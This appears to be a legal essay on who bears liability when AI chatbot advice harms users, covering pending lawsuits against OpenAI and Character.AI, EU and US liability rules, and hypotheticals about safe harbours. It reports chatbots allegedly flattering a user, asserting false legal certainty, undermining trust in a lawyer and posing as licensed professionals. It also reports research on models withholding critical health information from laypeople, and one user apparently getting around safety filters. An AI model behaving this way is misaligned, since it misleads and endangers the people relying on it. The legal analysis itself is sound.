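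In the Business Times article *Chatbot glitches* (2025), Singaporean lawyers P Sivakumar and Dillion Chua extend the reasoning from professionals to companies. They discuss a High Court ruling that a lawyer's failure to verify AI-generated citations was "improper, unreasonable and negligent", and say that a bank is arguably also negligent if it deploys a chatbot that misleads customers with unverified statements.

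The comparison works only in part, because a lawyer can read a brief before filing it, while a bank cannot have a person approve every reply in a live conversation. But the bank can test its chatbot on the questions customers usually ask, and have it quote the bank's published policy instead of composing its own version. A bank that did neither would be in much the same position as a lawyer who signed a brief without reading it.

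## Can the company use its guidance against a user who was harmed?

When Marta sues, the vendor can point to the terms she accepted and the notice under the chat box. It might be making any of four arguments, each of which depends on different facts.

| How the company uses its guidance | What has to be true | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| As a contract term | The user agreed to it, and the law lets it cover this kind of harm | Caps or ends the claim, or sends it to a private arbitrator |
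| As a warning | It was adequate for the danger that caused the harm | Defeats a complaint about missing warnings, but not always one about design |
| As proof of misuse | The company could not reasonably have foreseen the use | Can defeat a product claim |
| As evidence of comparative fault | The user was careless, and this contributed to the harm | Reduces the compensation, and in some states ends the claim |

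Companies usually make several of these arguments at once, which can hide how little some of them have to do with the harm.

### Terms of use as a contract

To enforce its terms, a company has to prove that the user agreed to them, but not that she read them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and that the user must clearly show agreement, for example by ticking a box. The company lost because it had put the link to its terms in tiny grey type. A user who clicks "agree" without opening a clearly visible link to the terms is normally bound by them.

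The company also has to produce the version of its terms that was in effect when the user followed the advice. OpenAI's current terms took effect in January 2026, so they can't govern advice that someone followed in 2025.

Even a valid clause may not protect the vendor from an injury claim. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), disclaimers and waivers do not block or reduce a product claim for harm to a person. Negligence claims are less protected. Many states, for example, let a ski resort rely on a signed waiver. But in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital required a patient to sign before admission. The factors it considered included whether the service was important to the public and whether the customer could pay more for protection against carelessness. Marta could argue that an assistant promoted for health questions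 is a similar service. The vendor could reply that she needed the assistant less than the patient needed a hospital bed, because she could have asked a pharmacist for free.

The terms matter more for financial losses. Under OpenAI's liability cap, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even if a wrong answer about a lease had cost her $30,000. To recover more, she would need a statute that overrides the cap or a court that finds it unfair.

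The terms can also affect claims indirectly. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, says that suing for malpractice requires some agreement to give legal advice, so OpenAI makes such a claim harder by telling users that it isn't giving any. OpenAI's terms also include arbitration provisions. Arbitrators usually decide cases in private, so if the company enforces those provisions, few of its defences will produce public rulings.

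### Breaking the rules is not always misuse

In product law, using a product against the maker's wishes is not enough to count as misuse. Under California's standard jury instruction, the company must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Manufacturers can foresee that people will stand on chairs and drive too fast, so they have to allow for both.

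*LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a federal appeal under Louisiana law, shows how far this goes. A man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 mph, and a tyre that was safe only up to 85 mph came apart. Ford argued that this was not normal use. The court disagreed because Ford had marketed the car for its power and could readily expect some owners to use that power. The manual mentioned special tyres for sustained high speeds but did not tell owners whether their car had them.

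A vendor that cites its usage policy as proof of misuse has a problem, because listing a forbidden use shows that the vendor foresaw it. A ban helps the vendor more if the product also enforces it and the user had to defeat a safeguard to get around it.

OpenAI makes both arguments in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had made him psychologically dependent on it and that its safeguards had failed to respond properly to his suicidal thoughts.

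In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, the company said that Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI also cited a help page that advises users not to rely on output without independently verifying it.

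Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The terms are a weak contract defence here, since California lets minors cancel most contracts. The misuse argument is stronger if OpenAI can prove that Raine disguised his intentions, because a system can't respond to a danger it can't detect. But the hundred referrals count against that argument because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a user at risk, much as Tesla had recorded George McGee's 23 strikeouts. OpenAI also forbids promoting or facilitating suicide in its usage policies, so it can hardly call conversations about suicide unforeseeable.

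As warnings, the referrals were far better than a general notice, because they responded to what Raine wrote and told him where to get help. A jury could give them real weight. They don't settle the design question of whether the system should have ended those conversations or alerted someone. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to *AI in Health Care*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

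The advice to verify output seems irrelevant to the parents' main complaint, which is about how ChatGPT treated a boy in distress. Verifying output helps people avoid believing false statements, but it would not have changed that treatment.

The dispute was still open in November 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting for a San Francisco court to decide whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

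### Is a chatbot a product?

The limits on the misuse defence, like section 18's protection against waivers, come from product law, so they help a user only if a court treats the assistant as a product. The leading decision on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker and Google. The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service and its output was speech.

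In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She allowed product claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The ruling is narrow. Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision does not bind courts in California. Character.AI and Google settled with five families in January 2026, as ArentFox Schiff notes, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

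Her distinction is also harder to apply to a false answer than to a missing age check. On the same facts, Marta could complain about the content of a sentence, which would probably fail, or about an app that answers questions on drug interactions without looking up the answers. A court that allowed the second version would have to explain why almost any complaint about a wrong answer could not be reworded in the same way. One sensible limit would be to require the user to identify a specific feature that the vendor could have changed to prevent a whole class of such errors.

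### When the user's own carelessness counts

Comparative fault is usually the company's most realistic defence, because the court doesn't have to find that the user agreed to anything or did something extraordinary. The Supreme Court of Texas explained the defence's limits in *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999). Lee Sanchez died when his pickup rolled backwards after he got out, apparently because the gear lever had settled between park and reverse. His family proved that the transmission was defective, but the jury assigned him half the responsibility.

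The court held that consumers have no duty to discover a defect or guard against one. But it upheld the jury's division of responsibility because Sanchez had skipped ordinary precautions, such as setting the parking brake. These precautions were in the owner's manual, which his father thought Sanchez had probably read. So General Motors used its guidance against a user who was harmed, but only because the guidance matched what any careful driver does.

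By analogy, a user shouldn't lose money for failing to notice that a fluent answer was false, but she might lose some for skipping a step that a careful person would have taken whether or not the answer was right. Two recent suits against OpenAI would test this distinction.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued in July 2026. He alleges that from June 2024 ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and gave him a "personalized recovery plan". He had dizziness, unstable blood pressure and tenderness in his groin, and says ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that these were not serious, sometimes appealing to his religious beliefs. In July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries usually caused by a blood clot. According to ArentFox Schiff, his doctors attributed it to long periods of immobility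 from following ChatGPT's advice.

Winters alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers became less frequent as the conversations went on, which would mean he saw fewer warnings as his trust grew. He also cites OpenAI's system card for the model, GPT-4o, which mentioned the risk of emotional overreliance. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

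OpenAI will probably ask why the pastor didn't see a doctor. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes him as having delayed care, which suggests that he could have got it. Seeing a doctor about a year of worsening symptoms is a basic precaution. But most people decide whether to see a doctor by judging how serious their symptoms are, and he alleges that ChatGPT had already made that judgement for him. A layperson also has little reason to connect a sore groin with a clot that could reach the lungs. A jury that believed him could reasonably assign him some of the fault, but assigning him most of it would be harsh.

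ChatGPT Health, a newer product, recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of emergencies in an evaluation at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The result isn't direct evidence about GPT-4o in 2024, but a company that knows of it can foresee that a user with an emergency might stay at home.

Among other things, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its models from diagnosing people and to make them end conversations in medical emergencies. His case has joined other suits in San Francisco under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

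Klaus Elmfelt Aerenlund, a 60-year-old Danish man, sued in the same city on 2 November 2026. Tech Times UK's *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (2026) recounts his allegations. In March 2025 his landlord told him to remove one of his two dogs from his flat, and he also thought the landlord owed him money. He asked ChatGPT, which allegedly told him that he could stop paying rent and stay. It wrote that eviction was "legally impossible", citing "100% settled Danish tenancy law", and drafted a letter telling the landlord that he would stop paying. He withheld three months' rent, the landlord went to court, and the authorities evicted him in June 2026. He slept outdoors with his dogs for several weeks.

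The answer was badly wrong. Danish landlords can generally end a lease if a tenant has not paid within 14 days of a written demand. That rule would have been easy to find, and Danish lawyers run free advice sessions in many towns. The general notice under ChatGPT's chat box did not mention rent or eviction.

Aerenlund's share of the fault may depend on whether he relied on the answer before or after his landlord objected. Before the objection, he had a definite answer to a legal question and little sign that it was false. Once a written demand or court papers arrived, he had a specific warning from someone who was plainly prepared to evict him. If he could still have saved his home by paying, a jury could put much of the later loss on him. Courts already require fraud victims to investigate once they discover a warning sign.

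He alleges that when he questioned some of ChatGPT's claims, it told him, "You're not delusional — you're just ahead of the curve." He also alleges that it convinced him they were developing AI products worth billions of dollars together. By one count, he exchanged more than 41,000 messages with it over eight months. If a jury accepts that account, the company would be blaming him for confidence that its own product had kept reinforcing.

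OpenAI's contract defence would also be different in his case. OpenAI has separate terms for people in Denmark and for Americans, and a California court would have to decide which law governs an eviction that happened abroad.

### A claimant who never accepted the terms

All of these claimants used a chatbot or lost a child who did, but in March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over what someone else had done with ChatGPT. The complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits from the insurer and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't.

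She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge refused because "second thoughts are not a valid reason". She also brought a second lawsuit, in which she had filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers by the time Nippon Life sued. One of her requests cited a case that does not exist.

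Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- It helped her abuse the court process.
- It practised law without a licence.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. It also argued that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI said the complaint should be about people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

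OpenAI's terms cannot bind Nippon Life, which never agreed to them and received no warning. Nippon Life was not careless either, so OpenAI cannot argue comparative fault. The terms could still give OpenAI some evidence that it did not intend to lead a user into a hopeless lawsuit, because they tell users not to treat its product as a lawyer.

To win its claim about the settlement, Nippon Life has to prove that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally induced the breach. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT only predicts text and cannot know or intend anything. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks the company is being inconsistent, since it also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. That is a little unfair, because a law book can help people who have no lawyer without intending anything. Nippon Life argues more convincingly that the defendant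 is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. But it then has to show that OpenAI knew about one settlement among an enormous number of conversations, and its allegation that the company monitors chats is weak support for that.

#### The marketing and the date of the rule

In its complaint, the insurer Nippon Life mentions ChatGPT's bar exam result once, to make the point that passing the exam did not make ChatGPT a lawyer. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* and National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) make the complaint sound stronger than it is by stating that Nippon Life blames OpenAI's marketing of that result for Dela Torre's belief that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. The insurer quotes Dela Torre calling ChatGPT "a tool specifically designed to help" people without lawyers, but it does not claim that she got this idea from an advertisement. If she did,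 that would be worth adding to the complaint, because promotion can weaken a warning.

The same two commentaries date OpenAI's rule about legal advice to October 2024. Nippon Life gives the date as 29 October 2025 and alleges that nothing in the terms prohibited such use before then. OpenAI's published list of policy changes supports the 2025 date and shows no update in October 2024. But the rule probably existed in some form before the 2025 update, because the law firm Addleshaw Goddard had already described OpenAI's policies as restricting legal use without review by a qualified person, on the ground that its models were "not fine-tuned to provide legal advice".

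The date matters because Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for her case in January 2025. If the rule was new that October, OpenAI can't say that her earlier filings broke it. If it was older, OpenAI had recognised the risk for years and dealt with it mainly by telling users what not to do. *Designed to Cross* treats the update as an admission that the earlier product was unsafe. American courts would usually reject that argument, because the federal rules of evidence bar parties from using a later safety measure to prove earlier fault. Otherwise, companies would have a reason not to fix dangerous products.

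#### Would a product claim work better?

*Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon Life should treat ChatGPT as a defectively designed product, because a manufacturer cannot use a disclaimer to escape liability for an unreasonably dangerous design. It argues that OpenAI should have built in fixed refusals to give tailored legal conclusions.

This would avoid the terms of use, but Nippon Life's only loss was the money it spent on lawyers. In *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court held that product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses. It made an exception for businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide others in their dealings, but Nippon Life didn't rely on anything ChatGPT wrote. The proposed design also has a drawback, because a system that refused every tailored legal question would have refused the many tenants and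 employees it could have helped.

According to Kalish, the case was still pending on 9 October 2026, with no ruling on the motion to dismiss. Kalish also notes that Nippon Life chose an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals instead of a 1917 law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. Even if Nippon Life loses because of that choice, another claimant could try the 1917 law.

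### When the answer contradicts the notice

Aerenlund's screen showed a notice that ChatGPT could make mistakes, directly below an answer that allegedly described the law as 100% settled. Pennsylvania alleges something more extreme in a suit against Character Technologies, according to ArentFox Schiff. The state says the company's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and made up a licence number, although the company displays notices that its characters are fictional.

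The Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states apply to sales of goods, has a rule for contradictions like these. Suppose a dealer writes "new brakes fitted in May" on a form that disclaims all promises about the car. A court tries to read the two together. If it can't reasonably do so, it enforces the specific promise despite the general disclaimer, and the buyer can sue over the brakes.

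A conversation with an assistant is not normally a sale of goods, and the vendor has a better reply than the dealer because its notice is about the answers themselves. A user who knows that any answer may be wrong knows that this includes answers that claim certainty. If a confident tone cancelled the notice, the notice would hardly ever apply, because assistants write most of their answers confidently.

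That reply works when the assistant's answer was wrong but didn't contradict the notice, as when it told Marta that she could take the cold remedy with her tablets. A court could fairly count the notice against her, but only a little, because it was vague and left her to decide what was important enough to check.

The company's guidance helps it much less when the assistant's answer discourages checking. The notice asks users to judge which answers need checking, but an assistant that calls eviction legally impossible implies that this answer doesn't. Dela Torre had already consulted a professional, and ChatGPT allegedly persuaded her to distrust him. In *Stevens*, the California court let a jury find that a drug company's promotion had cancelled its own warning. A vendor that supplies both the warning and the reassurance is in a similar position. It is also easier for the vendor to train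 its model not to claim certainty about someone's tenancy or symptoms than for the user to recognize that the certainty is unjustified.

If the assistant specifically told the user she had nothing to check, a court should not let the vendor's general notice override that answer. The court could still reduce her compensation if she ignored a warning from somewhere else, such as a landlord's written demand. If the assistant had told Marta that the combination was completely safe and that she needn't ask a pharmacist, the vendor should not be able to use its notice against her, but it could still ask why she hadn't opened the leaflet.

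## Should following the guidance protect users by rule?

Courts have decided case by case how much credit a user deserves for following a vendor's guidance. Lawmakers could instead set a rule, so that a caterer or a landlord would know before acting which checks were enough. So far, they have mostly written rules that limit what vendors and deployers can do with their warnings and terms. Only one American bill comes close to protecting users who follow those warnings and terms.

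### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the EU's strict liability rules for defective products. It counts software as a product and applies to products first put on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an existing assistant comes under the new ones if its vendor substantially modifies it with an update.

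A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The table shows how a court would treat usage guidance under that test if Marta and the caterer lived in the EU.

| Issue | The rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The court considers them along with the product's design and presentation | The notice under the chat box counts, but so does the rest of the product |
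| Warnings | They cannot make an otherwise defective product safe | The notice is not a complete defence |
| Misuse | The product must be safe for reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse | The vendor has to expect questions about medicines |
| The victim's own fault | The court may reduce or refuse compensation | Marta may lose money for not opening the leaflet |
| Somebody else's fault | It does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim | The caterer's carelessness does not reduce her guest's claim against the vendor |
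| Exclusion clauses | They have no effect on the victim's claim | The vendor cannot use a liability cap against Marta |

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains its rule on warnings in its opening notes. A company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable misuse includes children's behavior and the mistakes of a machine operator whose attention wanders.

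Following the guidance would help Marta mainly on the question of her own fault. If she had opened the leaflet and found nothing about blood pressure, the vendor could hardly call her careless. But the court would still decide whether she was, because the directive doesn't guarantee protection to people who follow instructions.

The directive's rule on other people's fault favors bystanders. In the Tesla case, a Florida jury put 67% of the blame on the driver, so the victims could claim a third of their compensatory damages from Tesla. Under the directive, the company would owe them the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

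Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. Claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this presumption.

The directive may still not cover the most common complaint about an assistant, that it gave a false answer. AI systems are products under the directive, but information is not. In 2021 the EU's highest court held under the old rules that a newspaper containing bad health advice was not a defective product. A reader had followed an article's advice to leave grated horseradish on her ankle for hours, when the limit was a few minutes. A vendor will compare its assistant's answer to that article. Marta could reply that somebody wrote the article in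 advance, while the assistant produced her answer by running software, which the directive does cover. Courts have not yet decided which view is right.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Marta could use it to claim her hospital bill, but Aerenlund could not use it to claim losses from following bad advice about rent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear the losses its agent causes.

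The directive also does not protect users who harm other people. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. Using it does not make her a manufacturer, but she remains responsible for her mistakes under the existing rules, and the same is true of the caterer.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany published its law on 27 October, but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry draft, according to Januschewsky. People generally cannot use a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law, so Austrian claimants may have to wait. Politicians disagree about whether to go further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament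 called in October for a new AI liability law to replace the proposal the Commission withdrew. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

### New York and California

The original text of A222, a New York bill from Assembly member Clyde Vanel, covers organisations with more than twenty employees that use a chatbot in place of a human representative (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A222A*, 2025). These organisations could not disclaim liability for materially misleading or incorrect information from the chatbot that costs a user money or causes other demonstrable harm. They would escape liability if they corrected the information and substantially made good the harm within 30 days of hearing about it.

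If the bill had applied, Air Canada could have used that exception to end its dispute with Moffatt by fixing the chatbot and paying the difference in fares within a month.

The bill excludes developers that license their technology to the business. If a wholesaler's chatbot runs on Claude, the wholesaler could not disclaim the chatbot's answers, but the ban would not apply to Anthropic. It is less clear whether the ban would cover OpenAI when people use ChatGPT directly, since it concerns chatbots that act on the company's behalf. OpenAI would probably argue that ChatGPT's answers about cold remedies do not represent the company's views.

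A222 was still in an Assembly committee in January 2026. It lapses with the 2025–2026 session unless lawmakers pass it.

California has already enacted a narrower rule. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A Californian caterer therefore could not tell a court that the assistant had decided about the sauce. She could still argue that her reliance was reasonable, because the law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

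### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, including financial harm. It uses "deployer" for anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, so Marta and the caterer would both be deployers. Four of its terms bear on usage guidance:

- Developers must warn about reasonably foreseeable risks in a way that suits an ordinary user. They need not warn about open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to a child.
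- Neither developers nor deployers may use their terms to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability.
- A user is liable as if she were the developer if she substantially modifies the system, or if she intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use and this causes the harm.
- A court must dismiss the user from the case, if she asks, when she has done neither of these things and the developer is in court and able to pay.

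The last term is close to a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. If the caterer's question about nuts was an intended use of the assistant, her guest's suit under the Act would continue only against the vendor.

But the protection has weak points. The developer can specify the intended use, and courts would infer it from the product's market only if the developer has not. A vendor could therefore write "not for legal questions" in its terms and accuse a landlord of misuse for asking one, even if its assistant answers thousands of them a day. The bill also lets a claimant hold the user liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A caterer who relied on an assistant from a small foreign start-up could have to pay for the start-up's design faults. And because the dismissal applies to suits under the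 Act, her guest might still be able to sue her under state law.

BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. According to the National Law Review, it would apply even to harm that occurred before it became law, provided the claimant sued afterward.

### Three possible rules for a landlord

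These measures leave open what a user should gain by following the guidance. Lawmakers could give her a full safe harbour, which would free her from liability. They could have courts presume she was careful until somebody proves otherwise. Or they could have courts treat her compliance as one piece of evidence among others, roughly as American courts already treat a doctor's compliance with a package insert.

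Suppose Owen rents out one flat. When his tenant Lena moves out, he asks an assistant how long he has to return her $1,500 deposit. It answers 60 days and cites a page from the state housing office. He opens the page, which also gives 60 days, and returns the money on day 55. But the page is out of date, and the limit is now 30 days. Lena needed the money for the deposit on her next flat. She loses that flat and spends $600 on a hostel while she looks for another.

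Owen followed the vendor's guidance to check important answers against a source before acting. Whether he has to pay the $600 depends on the rule and on what else happened.

| What else happened | Full safe harbour | Presumption of care | One piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the page showed its age | Lena bears the loss | Lena probably bears it | It could go either way |
| A banner on the page said that the law had changed | Lena bears the loss | Owen probably pays | Owen probably pays |
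| Lena emailed him the new law on day 29 | Lena bears the loss | Owen pays | Owen pays |

The full safe harbour gives poor results in the last two rows because it protects Owen even after a clear warning. Lawmakers could add an exception for people who know or should know that the answer is wrong. But a court would then have to decide what Owen should have noticed, and the rule would lose much of its certainty.

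The other two rules differ less than they seem to, because in an ordinary negligence case Lena already has to prove that Owen was careless, so a presumption that he was careful adds little. The presumption would matter more if a court treated his breach of the deposit law as proof of negligence, as many American courts do with laws meant to prevent a particular kind of harm. Owen would then still be presumed careful, and Lena would have to identify something specific that he should have done.

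If Owen is protected, Lena has few other ways to recover her $600. Like the wedding guest, she never relied on the assistant's answer, so she can't easily sue the vendor for negligent misrepresentation, and the EU directive doesn't cover lost money. *Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, summarises a 2023 essay in which Jane Bambauer suggests that courts begin by treating AI output like search results or mass media, which would start vendors at a low level of liability. If a court did this and also gave Owen a safe harbour, Lena would have nobody to sue.

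### Why protect people who follow the guidance?

A legal reward for following the guidance would give users a reason to read what they now ignore. The effect on someone like Marta would probably be small, since people who don't open the terms won't learn about the reward either. Landlords are more likely to respond because they already use standard forms and belong to associations that could tell them which steps to take.

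A fixed rule would also help people who have no adviser. A company with 5,000 flats can ask its lawyers how much checking is reasonable, but Owen has to guess, and he finds out whether he guessed right only if somebody sues him. He could easily follow a rule to open the cited page and look for its date.

Supporters can also argue that the vendor should bear the loss because it controls the assistant's accuracy. One correction to how the assistant handles deposit law would protect every tenant whose landlord asks about it, while Owen can check only his own answer. This is a good reason to make vendors pay, but a safe harbour for Owen wouldn't do that unless lawmakers also gave Lena a claim against the vendor. The AI LEAD Act is better designed in this respect, because it normally lets the user out of the case only while a developer that can pay remains in it.

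### Problems with letting the vendor write the rule

If following the guidance protects users, the vendor that writes it decides how easily they can qualify for that protection. Owen satisfied Microsoft's instruction to check before acting. He could not satisfy Anthropic's consumer terms if a court read them literally, and a court might decide that Anthropic's rule on qualified review of housing recommendations covers deposits too. Lena's right to compensation would then depend on which assistant her landlord used.

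Instructions that vendors write to protect themselves would cause a further problem. If lawmakers protected only users who followed the instruction not to treat output as professional advice, Owen could lose protection for asking the kind of question people ask a lawyer, however well he checked the answer.

A full safe harbour can discourage useful checks. Suppose Owen has opened the page, but there is still a 3% chance he has the deadline wrong, and a mistake would cost Lena $600. A ten-minute call to the housing office would cost him $5 of his time and catch nine mistakes in ten. The call would save Lena $16.20 on average, so he should make it. But the safe harbour already protects him, so he has little to gain by calling, and Lena bears all the remaining risk. Like the wedding guest, she never agreed to it, and she may not even know that her landlord uses an assistant.

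### Would vendors respond by withholding information?

Moving losses from users to vendors could make assistants less helpful. Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that companies already train their models to tell laypeople less about their health, partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits over bad advice. The title recalls defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

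In IatroBench, a study of six leading models, Gringras found that the models withheld critical information from laypeople but gave it to people who appeared to be doctors. Gringras describes a woman who tells a chatbot about persistent headaches, poor peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. It replies that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes, and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a doctor describes the same symptoms, it names a likely tumour of the pituitary gland and recommends a scan. Withholding such information matters most to people who have no doctor to ask. Gringras cites a figure of more than 580,000 health questions sent to AI systems each day from areas with poor access to hospitals.

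According to Gringras, withholding information can make a company liable. American law doesn't generally require people to help a stranger, but someone who starts to help must not carelessly leave the stranger worse off. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), staff at a New York department store moved a sick woman to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. Moving her had kept her away from people who might have called an ambulance. A reassuring answer from a chatbot could likewise stop a user from seeking care. The company would also struggle to argue that a fuller answer was impractical, since its model already gives one to doctors.

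The difference between the answers may not come from fear of lawsuits, since a vendor might simplify answers for laypeople to avoid confusing or frightening them. Vendors also let medical disclaimers almost disappear from their models' answers by 2025, which would be surprising if lawsuits were their main worry.

The legal argument also has a gap, because it applies only to assistants that start to help and do it badly. A vendor could avoid liability by having its assistant refuse every question about symptoms, which would leave users with even less information. Vendors that promote health features are unlikely to do this under present law, but they might if they had to pay for every injury.

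Some campaigners want a rule close to this. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) offers state lawmakers a model law that would make a chatbot's provider liable for any injury it causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Marta's claim would be much simpler under that law. But the vendor could reduce its liability by refusing questions like hers, so it would have a strong reason to refuse many that its assistant usually answers correctly.

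### Negligence as an alternative

A vendor has less reason to refuse to answer useful questions if it has to pay damages only when it was careless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, partly because negligence law takes more account of the benefits a developer's product brings to others.

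Suppose answering questions about symptoms is worth $10 million a year to users, causes $2 million of harm that reasonable care would not prevent, and earns the vendor $1 million. If the vendor had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 million a year and probably stop answering, although users gain far more than they lose. Under a negligence rule, a careful vendor could continue. The injured users would bear the $2 million themselves, which is the main objection to this approach.

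Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways to suit these models. Developers would owe a duty of care covering financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Courts would also adopt a malfunction doctrine. If a model did something close to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people can legitimately expect, the claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

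The malfunction doctrine could help Marta, who has no access to the vendor's testing records. She could argue that people can legitimately expect an assistant not to approve a dangerous combination of common medicines. The vendor would reply that its notice told her to expect mistakes, so the court would have to decide how far a general notice can lower legitimate expectations. The doctrine would probably not help Lena, because her loss was financial and giving an outdated deadline is an ordinary error rather than a malfunction.

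Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work. Usage guidance has the same problem. If a vendor tells users that its assistant often overlooks interactions with blood-pressure drugs, they can act on the warning, but a claimant can also use it as evidence that the vendor knew about the fault. A general notice carries less legal risk for the vendor, even though it is less useful to Marta.

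### What the guidance would need

The more protection a rule gives the user, the better the guidance behind it has to be.

| Condition | Full safe harbour | Presumption of care | One piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific instructions | Essential | Essential | Helpful; the court can give vague ones little weight |
| Checks that an ordinary user can carry out | Essential | Essential | Helpful; the court can allow for the difficulty |
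| Approval by someone other than the vendor | Essential | Needed, unless courts can disregard poor guidance | Unnecessary |
| Another source of compensation for third parties | Essential | Desirable | Unnecessary |

Today's guidance for ordinary users is good enough to support only the last rule. Under that rule, a court can give Owen credit for opening the source without treating the vendor's wording as a legal standard, and it can ignore an instruction that nobody could follow.

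A presumption would be reasonable for narrow tasks with approved guidance. For example, a state housing office could approve a short procedure for landlords with questions about deposits. The steps might be to find the deadline on the office's current page, confirm the date of the page, and call the office if the tenant disagrees. The office would have to keep that page up to date, which it failed to do in Owen's case, and review the procedure when the law or the assistant changed. No regulator could sensibly approve "check important info", because it doesn't specify a check.

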